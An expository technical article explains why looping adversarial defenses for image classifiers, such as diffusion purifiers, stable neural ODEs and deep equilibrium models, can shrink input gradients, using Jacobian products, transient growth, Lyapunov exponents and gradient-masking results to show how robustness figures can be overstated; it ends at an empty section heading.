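# Contracting loops and vanishing input gradients in adversarial defenses

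## Looping defenses and the gradients used to test them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. When the model is an image classifier, which assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Some defenses run the picture, or the network's internal representation of it, through the same step many times before assigning a label. Each pass should remove a little of the attacker's change, for instance by pulling the picture toward the set of natural images.

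Repetition also makes such a defense hard to test. Most attacks calculate how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel, then change the pixels in the direction that increases the error. When the defense repeats many steps, this calculation can produce numbers so small or inaccurate that the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, which makes the measured robustness too high.

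### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

A classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels an image $x$ as $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as a valid image within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that receives a label other than $y$. The distance $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit.

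On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 per pixel. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color channels, which makes 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Many papers rescale the numbers to the range from 0 to 1 and write the limit as about 0.031. The limit bounds the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute change in any single number.

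Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the figure is only an upper bound on the share of images that are safe within that limit.

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

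$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ updates, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region if the step has left it. With a maximum-norm limit, it clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The fast gradient sign method is the version with a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

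The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by 1, −1 or 0. A gradient of (0.002, −0.5, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0), and the attack moves the first two values by the same amount. This suits the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. Dividing the whole gradient by a million leaves the update unchanged, as long as the computer still gets the signs right. A small gradient therefore does not stop PGD on its own. The attack fails when rounding turns entries into zeros or when numerical error flips their signs.

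Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD is a good general test. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better solutions. But their experiments used ordinary networks without long loops, and the conjecture depends on the gradients being usable.

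### Jacobians and contraction

Whether a gradient vanishes in a loop depends on how each step changes small differences between its inputs. A few terms from linear algebra describe this.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | The matrix of first derivatives of a map, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input | For F(a, b) = (a², 3b) at a = 1, the diagonal entries are 2 and 3, so adding 0.01 to a adds about 0.02 to the first output |
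| Singular values | The factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions | A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has singular values 3 and 0.5 |
| Spectral norm | The largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector | 3 for the same matrix |
| Spectral radius | The largest absolute eigenvalue, which sets the long-run rate of growth or decay under repeated application | Eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.9 give 0.9, a long-run loss of about 10% per application |
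| Contraction | A map that brings every two points closer by at least a fixed factor below one, in some stated norm | F(u) = 0.5u + 1 takes 0 and 4 to 1 and 3, which halves the distance |

The last example also has a fixed point, a state that the step leaves unchanged. Repeatedly applying $0.5u + 1$ to any starting number leads to this point, which is 2.

It is easy to confuse the spectral norm with the spectral radius, and the two can differ a lot. Take the matrix

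$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5 and applying $A$ repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero. The singular values are about 2.12 and 0.12, so a single application can more than double a vector's length, and $A$ is not a contraction in the Euclidean norm. If we count the second coordinate ten times as heavily when measuring length, the largest stretch falls to about 0.61, and $A$ is a contraction in that norm. A claim that a defense contracts is therefore incomplete without the norm, especially since the attacker's limit is usually measured in yet another norm.

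### Two kinds of loop

A looping defense is a classifier, or a stage in front of one, that repeatedly applies a step $F$ to an input or internal state before the label is read out. Starting from $h_0$, $K$ applications of $F$ produce the final state $h_K$, which a readout turns into scores. The readout is often a single linear layer but sometimes a complete classifier.

In a start-only loop the image is only the starting state:

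$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_{k+1} = F(h_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the step at $h_k$, and let $\ell(h_K)$ be the loss as a function of the final state. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_0^{\top} J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{K-1}^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(h_K)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image includes the product of all $K$ matrices, which can become tiny if each matrix shrinks vectors. If a network first encodes the image into features, the encoder's Jacobian adds one more factor. The formula also holds when the step changes from one pass to the next, as it does in most diffusion models.

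Most purification methods have this form. Purification passes an image through a generative or denoising model before classification. In the diffusion version, as Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain, the defense adds random noise to the image and then removes noise over many steps. Too little noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. Another version uses Langevin sampling, which Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, write as

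$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)}) + \eta z_k$$

The network $U$ assigns low energy to images that resemble its training data, $\eta$ is a step size, and $z_k$ is random noise. Each step moves the image toward lower energy and adds a small amount of noise. For a fixed draw of noise, the Jacobian is $I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With small steps, differences between two images shrink in directions where the energy surface curves upward and grow where it curves downward, so the formula alone does not guarantee that the step is a contraction.

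Researchers are still developing purifiers. *NADD* (2026) uses diffusion models with 38 steps, few enough for its evaluation to compute gradients through the full process.

Stable neural ODEs apply the same idea to features inside the network. A neural ODE is a layer that treats its input as the starting point of an ordinary differential equation and returns the state at a later time $T$. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proposes SODEF, a defense that extracts features from the image, runs such an equation on them and applies a fixed linear readout. Training pushes the eigenvalues of the equation's Jacobian toward negative real parts, the condition for small deviations to decay in continuous time. For example, an eigenvalue of −2 multiplies a small deviation by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, over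 one unit of time. Kang and colleagues argue that a perturbation near a stable equilibrium therefore dies out before the readout. However, their training constraints hold on average over the data, and the feature extractor may enlarge an attacker's change before it reaches the equation.

Some feedback networks are also start-only. CNN-F, introduced in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020), encodes the image once. It then alternates between predicting a label and regenerating the features that label would imply, and moves the current features partway toward the regenerated ones.

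An input-injected loop receives the image again at every step:

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, x), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The main example is the deep equilibrium model, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) introduced for text and other sequences in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. Its output is a fixed point $h^* = F(h^*, x)$, equivalent to the output of an infinitely deep network whose layers all share the same weights. The simplest way to find it, described in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), is to start from zero and apply $F$ repeatedly until the state changes by no more than a set tolerance. In practice, faster equation solvers usually replace plain repetition. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that repetition reaches the fixed point from any starting state if $F$ is a contraction in $h$. General deep equilibrium models have no such guarantee, and Yang, Pang and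 Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that training on adversarial examples can make the equilibrium slower to reach or break the fixed-point structure.

Predify, a feedback network (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021), also receives the same unchanged image at every time step. At each step, every layer mixes the signal from the layer below with its own previous state, a prediction from the layer above and a correction for reconstruction error. By default, the signal from below has a weight of 0.8. Choksi and colleagues nonetheless describe the effect as projection toward the learned manifold, the surface or region near which natural images lie.

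A defense described as a "projection" can therefore use either kind of loop, depending on whether the image $x$ appears in the update. Defense-GAN (2018) searches for an output of a generative model that lies close to $x$. The quantity it minimizes includes $x$, so its loop is input-injected, even though people usually group it with purifiers. Contraction erases the influence of the starting state, which in a start-only loop is the image itself. A deep equilibrium model instead starts from a vector of zeros, which carries no information.

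### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the result obfuscated gradients and distinguished three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative or because of numerical instability. One defense replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

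Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a defense randomly resizes the image or switches off some of the network's neurons, a gradient computed on one random draw may be a poor guide to how the network behaves on the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients typically come from loops in the defense. Athalye and colleagues observed that a defense which feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next amounts to an extremely deep network, whose gradient can become too small or too large to use.

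"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. None had mathematical guarantees, and all were claimed to be robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the model and the defense in full but cannot predict the defense's random draws. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Only two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, were classified as having vanishing or exploding gradients. The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

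A single loop can have several of these problems at once. A diffusion purifier is both random and deep, and its numerical solver can introduce errors. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of a standard attack suite on such purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high randomness and the memory needed to calculate the gradient. Du and colleagues reduce memory use with gradient checkpointing. They store the intermediate images and recompute each step during the backward pass, which gives the exact chain-rule product.

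### The standard attacks

Evaluations of looping defenses use a few methods besides plain PGD. One is the backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defense normally in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome part with a simpler, differentiable function when computing the gradient. If a purifier's output closely resembles its input, the replacement can be the identity function, which removes the long product of Jacobians from the calculation.

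Expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced, averages gradients over many random draws of the defense.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks, including two versions of PGD that choose step sizes automatically. It needs no tuning for each new defense.

A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches of the image at random positions. It uses no local gradient, so gradient masking does not affect it, and it is one of the components of AutoAttack. Another gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates a direction from the model's outputs for randomly perturbed copies of the image.

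### When an attack fails

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD was less effective against CNN-F when it went through the entire loop than when it targeted only the first pass. In a version that averages its scores over the iterations, robust accuracy was 55.02% against the end-to-end attack and 48.72% against the first-pass attack. This is unexpected, because an attacker who can differentiate through a whole defense should do at least as well as one who ignores part of it. Huang and colleagues reported the lower figure as the model's robustness and attributed the weaker end-to-end attack to the depth of the loop and to their approximation of operations without derivatives. The CIFAR-10 model ran only two iterations, so depth alone seems an unlikely cause.

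In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a network with a provably stable differential equation in its first layer and trained it only on ordinary images. It kept 62.35% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 0.031, against 45.24% for a comparable adversarially trained network. But its robustness did not hold up under SPSA or the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based method with a different objective. They traced the PGD result to numerical solvers whose adaptive step size corrupts the gradient. The stability proof does not rule this out, because it shows only that sufficiently small input changes stay small, not that 0.031 is small enough.

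Long loops can also have gradients that work well when computed properly. The original evaluation of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, used approximate gradients and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and averaged over randomness, which reduced the robust accuracy of the same type of defense to between 43% and 46%. The product of Jacobians had evidently not vanished, and the earlier attack had used a poor approximation of it. The stronger attack still failed on more than 40% of the images, and it is unclear whether the model is robust on those images or the gradient is useless there.

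## How repeated contraction shrinks a gradient

### The product of step Jacobians

Suppose an attacker changes the starting image of a start-only loop by a very small vector $\delta_0$. The first step turns this into a change of about $J_0\delta_0$ in the state, and the second turns that into $J_1J_0\delta_0$. After $K$ steps the change is

$$\delta_K \approx M_K\,\delta_0, \qquad M_K = J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0$$

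The matrix $M_K$ is the loop's total Jacobian. The order of the factors matters, because multiplying matrices in a different order usually gives a different result. The chain-rule formula for the input gradient contains the transpose of the same matrix, so it shortens to

$$\nabla_x L = M_K^{\top}\,\nabla \ell(h_K)$$

A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so a loop that shrinks every small change to the image by at least a factor of 100 also shrinks every gradient passing back through it by at least that factor. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) point out this symmetry in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* for recurrent neural networks, which update an internal state repeatedly as they read a sequence.

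The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. If every step Jacobian has spectral norm at most $L$, then

$$\|M_K\| \le L^K \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\nabla_x L\| \le L^K\,\|\nabla \ell(h_K)\|$$

If each step can multiply the loss gradient's length by at most 0.9, at most 35% of that length is left after 10 steps, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100. If the limit differs between steps, the overall bound is the product of the limits, so a single step that can stretch the gradient by a factor of 20 cancels the guaranteed shrinkage of about 28 steps at 0.9. An encoder in front of the loop can have the same effect.

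A limit below 1 guarantees that the gradient shrinks, but the gradient may also shrink when the limit is above 1. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives an example with eight state variables, in which each step keeps 0.368 of the old state and adds the output of a tanh function. The norm bound guarantees convergence only if the gain, a factor that scales the weights inside the tanh, is below 0.117. In simulation, the loop converged at gains up to 0.25 and failed to converge from 0.30 upward. The bound is too strict because it uses tanh's maximum slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope at the fixed point is smaller.

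### The long-run rate near a fixed point

As a loop approaches a fixed point $h^*$, its step Jacobians approach $J^*$, the Jacobian at that point. Each further step then multiplies the product of step Jacobians by nearly the same matrix. As $K$ grows, the $K$-th root of $\|(J^*)^K\|$ tends to the spectral radius of $J^*$, as it does for any square matrix.

If the spectral radius of $J^*$ is below 1, there is a norm in which every application of $J^*$ shrinks vectors by a factor as close to the spectral radius as desired. Converting back to Euclidean length introduces a constant factor, which can be large but does not grow with the number of steps, so it does not change the long-run rate.

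*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies this to start-only loops. If the spectral radius at the fixed point is below 1, the loop reaches the point easily, but the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state goes to zero, so small changes to the input barely affect the final state. If the spectral radius is above 1, the point repels almost all nearby states and the loop almost never reaches it. Convergence becomes very slow as the spectral radius approaches 1 from below.

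Repeated contraction erases differences only between starting states in the same basin of attraction, the set of states that end at a given fixed point. A loop with ten fixed points, one for each class, could erase all differences within each basin and still preserve the label, because the label depends only on which basin the image started in.

### Directions that shrink at different rates

The simplest example has two coordinates and the same Jacobian at every step:

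$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

After 50 steps, the first coordinate of a perturbation or gradient is multiplied by $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005, and the second by $0.5^{50}$, about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. A gradient of (1, 1) at the end of the loop becomes an input gradient of about $(0.005,\ 9 \times 10^{-16})$. It is much shorter and has turned from a 45-degree angle to almost exactly the direction of the first coordinate, which decays more slowly. The gradient turns much earlier than it vanishes. After 10 steps, its first entry is still 0.35, but it already lies within a fifth of a degree of the first axis.

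In this example the signs of both entries are still correct, so a PGD attack with the sign function would move both coordinates as before. That changes when the slow and fast directions are mixtures of pixels. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each step of the loop multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 0.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.5. Suppose the gradient at the end of the loop is (1, −0.5), so the attacker should raise the first value and lower the second. Passing the gradient back through one step gives (0.6, −0.15). After a second step it is (0.39, 0.015), and the attacker should now raise both values. This sign change is correct, because the loop nearly cancels opposite changes to the two values and lets more of a common change through.

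### Growth before decay

The next example shows how misleading eigenvalues can be:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & 10k \cdot 0.9^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^k \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every vector eventually shrinks to zero. But the upper-right entry contains the factor $k$, which at first grows faster than $0.9^{k-1}$ falls.

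| Steps | Spectral radius to the power of the steps | Actual norm of the product | Bound from the norm of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 38.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | 0.042 | 14.1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 63 | 0.0013 | 0.92 | 1.7 × 10⁶³ |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.030 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

The norm peaks at about 39 around steps 9 and 10 and first falls below 1 at step 63. If an attacker adds 0.01 to the second coordinate, the first coordinate has changed by 0.39 after ten steps. A defense that stopped there would amplify the attack, even though the step's spectral radius is below 1. Like the matrix $A$ earlier, the step is a contraction in a suitable norm, in this case one that weights the second coordinate 100 times as heavily as the first. The attacker's change of 0.01 has length 1 in that norm, so the contraction still allows the first coordinate to change by 0.39.

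Whether this growth appears in the gradient depends on the readout. If the loss depends only on the first coordinate of the final state, the gradient passes through the large entry and grows. If it depends only on the second, the gradient shrinks by 10% at every step.

This temporary increase is called transient growth. It requires a non-normal matrix, one that does not commute with its transpose (or, for complex matrices, its conjugate transpose). A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so its spectral norm equals its spectral radius, and the norm of its kth power equals the spectral radius raised to the kth power. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix can point in nearly the same direction, so a small vector can be the sum of two large, almost opposite components. If these components decay at different rates or rotate differently, they stop canceling and the vector grows.

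Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, uses a standard bound for matrices with a full set of eigenvectors:

$$\|J^k\| \le \kappa(V)\,\rho(J)^k$$

Here $\rho(J)$ is the spectral radius, and $\kappa(V)$ is the condition number of the eigenvector matrix $V$, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The condition number is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and equal in length, and it grows as they become closer to parallel. With a spectral radius of 0.99 and a condition number of 1,000, the bound allows a vector to be longer than it started for almost 700 steps. In Ghosh's worked example, a model of gradient descent with momentum, the spectral radius is about 0.95, but one step can stretch a vector about fivefold.

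The matrix $B$ has only one independent eigenvector, so this bound does not apply to it. The Kreiss constant covers such cases. It is defined as

$$\mathcal{K}(J) = \sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\|(zI-J)^{-1}\|$$

and measures how strongly the matrix responds to driving at complex frequencies $z$ just outside the unit circle. The largest norm among the powers of an $n \times n$ matrix lies between $\mathcal{K}$ and $en\mathcal{K}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For $B$ the constant is about 25, which places the peak between 25 and 136. The true value is 39.

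Real loops add another difficulty, since their Jacobian usually changes from step to step. Eigenvalues of the separate factors then do not determine even the long-run behavior. Consider

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All eigenvalues of $P$ and $Q$ are zero, and applying either matrix twice maps every vector to zero. But $PQ$ multiplies the first coordinate by 4, so a loop that alternates between the two matrices can double a vector's length at every step on average.

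In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) measured the size of this error in three trained language models. Each layer of these models uses attention matrices to mix information between positions in the text. Li averaged the matrices within each layer, removed a component that is the same in every such model, and multiplied the results across layers. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the norm of the product was about $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Multiplying the layers' spectral radii predicted $2 \times 10^{-11}$, too small by a factor of about 30 million. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the factor was about 100 billion. Multiplying the layers' norms instead gave an estimate that was too large by at least nine orders of magnitude in all three models. These calculations leave out the rest of each layer, including the skip connections that copy information past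 the attention step. When Li included an approximation of the skip connections, the eigenvalue estimate for GPT-2 was still too small by a factor of about 300.

Someone who checks only the eigenvalues of a defense's step can therefore conclude that a short loop damps perturbations when it amplifies them. They can also blame a failed attack on a vanished gradient when the gradient is still large after as many steps as the defense runs.

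### The finite-time Lyapunov spectrum

The singular values of the total Jacobian avoid both mistakes, because they describe the loop at its actual length and along its actual path. Their logarithms, divided by the number of steps, are the finite-time Lyapunov exponents:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{K}\ln \sigma_i(M_K), \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$$

The full list of exponents is the finite-time Lyapunov spectrum. A negative exponent means average shrinkage along one direction, a positive exponent means growth, and zero means no net change. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) defines the exponents the same way for neural ODEs solved in discrete steps, except that it divides by elapsed time instead of the number of steps. The values depend on the input because different images take different paths through the loop.

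For $D$ the exponents are $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ and $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$ for any number of steps. For $B$ they are 0.366 and −0.576 after 10 steps. The first exponent is positive because $B$ makes some vectors grow over those 10 steps, which can't be seen from its eigenvalues alone. As the loop gets longer, both exponents of $B$ approach −0.105, the logarithm of its spectral radius.

The gap between the first two exponents determines how strongly the gradient turns. The singular value decomposition writes the total Jacobian as a sum over pairs of unit vectors, $v_i$ in the space of inputs and $u_i$ in the space of final states. With $g = \nabla\ell(h_K)$, the input gradient is

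$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^{\top} g)\,v_i = e^{K\lambda_1}\left[(u_1^{\top} g)\,v_1 + e^{-K(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}(u_2^{\top} g)\,v_2 + \cdots\right]$$

The first exponent sets the overall scale, and the gap sets the relative weight of the second direction. In the 50-step example with $D$, the gap of 0.588 reduces the second term to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ of the first. Unless $g$ is almost perpendicular to $u_1$, the input gradient is nearly parallel to $v_1$, the change to the image that the loop shrinks least or stretches most.

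The direction of the gradient then depends mostly on the loop and very little on the loss. Changing the loss function changes $g$, but this only rescales the leading term or reverses its sign, so gradient attacks with different losses may all search along nearly the same line. This alignment is independent of shrinking. If all exponents equal −0.1, the gradient becomes tiny but can still point in any direction. With exponents of 0 and −0.6, it keeps its length but soon points along a single line. Equal eigenvalues do not prevent this alignment. Those of $B$ are identical, but after 10 steps the larger singular value is about 12,000 times the smaller one.

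Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in neural networks. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, they trained networks of different depths to separate two classes of points in a plane. Along the boundary between the classes, training made the largest singular value level off in deep networks, while the second kept falling exponentially. The ratio of the largest to the second therefore grew exponentially with depth. These networks had different weights in each layer, so the effect does not require a repeated step.

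Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, studied recurrent networks with 80 units and found that the ratio of the first to the $m$-th singular value grows roughly as $e^{K(\lambda_1-\lambda_m)}$. Checking this formula directly required 256 bits per number, because ordinary arithmetic cannot resolve such different scales. The usual method avoids computing the full product by following a set of perpendicular vectors through the loop, restoring their perpendicularity at regular intervals, and adding up the logarithms of the stretching factors. Engelken also trained networks with a penalty that pulled the exponents toward zero, which let them learn dependencies over longer times. Controlling only the spectral radius of the weights or of the individual step Jacobians did not give the same improvement. This suggests that the alignment between successive Jacobians matters as well as their individual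 sizes.

### Why resistance to noise makes derivatives vanish

So far the vanishing gradient has appeared as a nuisance. In the early 1990s, researchers who trained recurrent networks found that it was also tied to something they wanted. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, asked whether a network can keep a piece of information for a long time, ignore irrelevant noise meanwhile, and still learn by following gradients. They considered a state $a_t$ that changes according to

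$$a_t = M(a_{t-1}) + u_t$$

where $M$ is a differentiable map and $u_t$ is the input, which may be noise. To store one bit, the system keeps its state in one of two regions, each the basin of an attractor. An attractor can be a fixed point or a larger set, such as a cycle, to which nearby states converge. They call an attractor hyperbolic if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of $M$ are below 1 in absolute value at every point of it.

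In parts of the basin where $M$ stretches distances, small uncertainties grow and noise can push the state into another basin. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a smaller set around the attractor, made up of states from which the Jacobian of one or more steps always has all its eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value. The system is robustly latched while it stays in this set. Their main theorem is that if a system remains robustly latched, the derivative $\partial a_t/\partial a_0$ tends to zero as $t$ grows.

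Another theorem in the same paper links contraction to noise tolerance. Suppose the Jacobian has norm at most $\lambda < 1$ everywhere within distance $d$ of the state's noise-free path. If the actual state is within $d$ of that path, one step reduces the distance to at most $\lambda d$. Noise smaller than $(1-\lambda)d$ then cannot push the state beyond $d$, and the same argument applies at the next step. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $d = 1$, the system tolerates noise of up to 0.2 at every step indefinitely. The same $\lambda$ limits the derivative after 50 steps to $0.8^{50}$, about 0.00001. Stronger contraction, with $\lambda = 0.5$, raises the tolerated noise to 0.5 and lowers the limit on the derivative to $9 \times 10^{-16}$.

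Their simplest system, a single neuron that feeds back into itself, can be analyzed exactly. Its state follows $a_t = w\tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t$, where $h_t$ is the input. When $w$ is above 1 and there is no input, the state has two stable fixed points, one positive and one negative, so its sign stores one bit. The table gives the largest input that cannot flip the sign of a settled state, no matter how long the input lasts, and the derivative at the fixed point without input.

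| Weight $w$ | Largest harmless input | Derivative over 1 step | Derivative over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Raising the weight from 1.25 to 2 makes the memory almost seven times as resistant to a sustained push and reduces the 20-step derivative by more than eleven orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could learn the first few inputs that set this neuron's bit, and found that training rarely succeeded when the sequence was long.

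The theorem assumes hyperbolic attractors, and Bengio and colleagues left the chaotic case open. The definition of robust latching also uses eigenvalues, but the noise argument depends on norms. For example, the derivatives of the matrix $B$ eventually vanish, but $B$ first amplifies noise about 39-fold.

A stable memory can have a continuous attractor instead of a hyperbolic one. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or surface of fixed points, and the loop preserves differences along it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) explains that almost any small change to the system destroys such an attractor but leaves a surface with slow movement along it. Over a limited number of steps, this surface behaves much like the original attractor. A finite loop can therefore suppress noise in some directions and pass gradients along others. Bengio and colleagues covered a related case in which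 only part of the state converges to an attractor, so the derivative vanishes only for that part.

### Conditions on the weights

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, turned the analysis into conditions that can be checked from a network's weights. Their network follows

$$x_t = W\sigma(x_{t-1}) + W_{\text{in}}u_t + b$$

where $W$ holds the recurrent weights, $W_{\text{in}}$ the input weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function applied to each entry. The Jacobian of one step is $W$ multiplied by a diagonal matrix of the slopes $\sigma'$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible slope, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid.

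| Network | Sufficient for long-term gradients to vanish | Necessary for them to explode |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Spectral radius of $W$ below 1 | Spectral radius of $W$ above 1 |
| Nonlinear | Largest singular value of $W$ below $1/\gamma$ | Largest singular value of $W$ above $1/\gamma$ |

The nonlinear condition follows from the norm bound. Each step Jacobian has norm at most $\gamma$ times the largest singular value of $W$, so if that product is below 1, the derivative across $K$ steps shrinks at least geometrically. With the sigmoid, even a weight matrix that can double a vector's length gives step Jacobians with norm at most 0.5.

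The gradient may vanish even with a singular value above $1/\gamma$, because units in the flat part of tanh have slopes near zero. The linear conditions describe the limit of infinitely many steps, so $B$ satisfies the condition for vanishing despite its early growth.

An earlier version of the paper, the 2012 preprint by Pascanu and colleagues, used the largest eigenvalue in the nonlinear condition. A small example shows why this fails. The matrix

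$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has only zero eigenvalues. But if the second unit is saturated, with slope near 0, while the first has slope 1, the step Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 2 and the gradient can double at every step. The largest singular value of $W$ is 4, so the published condition correctly gives no guarantee of vanishing.

Both papers analyze training, where the gradient with respect to the weights is a sum over all time steps. When the long-term terms vanish, the recent ones remain, and the network still learns short-term patterns. The input gradient of a start-only loop has no recent terms, because the image enters only at the beginning and the whole gradient must pass through all $K$ Jacobians.

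### One cause for two effects

Consider a start-only loop whose step Jacobians have norm at most $\lambda < 1$ throughout a convex region that contains the clean image, the altered image and all the states they pass through. If $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $h_K(x)$ is the final state reached from image $x$, then

$$\|h_K(x+\delta) - h_K(x)\| \le \lambda^K\|\delta\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\nabla_x L\| \le \lambda^K\|\nabla\ell(h_K)\|$$

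For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 8/255 in every entry has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 50 steps, it changes the final state by at most 0.009. This limit holds for every perturbation of that size in the region, including any that gradient attacks would miss. If the readout needs a larger change to switch labels, no such perturbation can change the image's label, and the gradient would be small because the defense works.

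A vanishing gradient does not imply resistance to perturbations, because the gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighborhood of one image, while the first inequality needs contraction along the whole way to the altered image. As Pascanu and colleagues note, when the derivative with respect to an earlier state vanishes, the system is close to converging on an attractor that it would reach from anywhere nearby. The size of the gradient does not measure how far "nearby" extends, and a perturbation within the attacker's limit may put the starting point in another attractor's basin. A vanishing gradient is therefore compatible both with real resistance to noise and with an attack that has missed existing adversarial examples.

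## What projection toward a learned manifold shrinks and what it preserves

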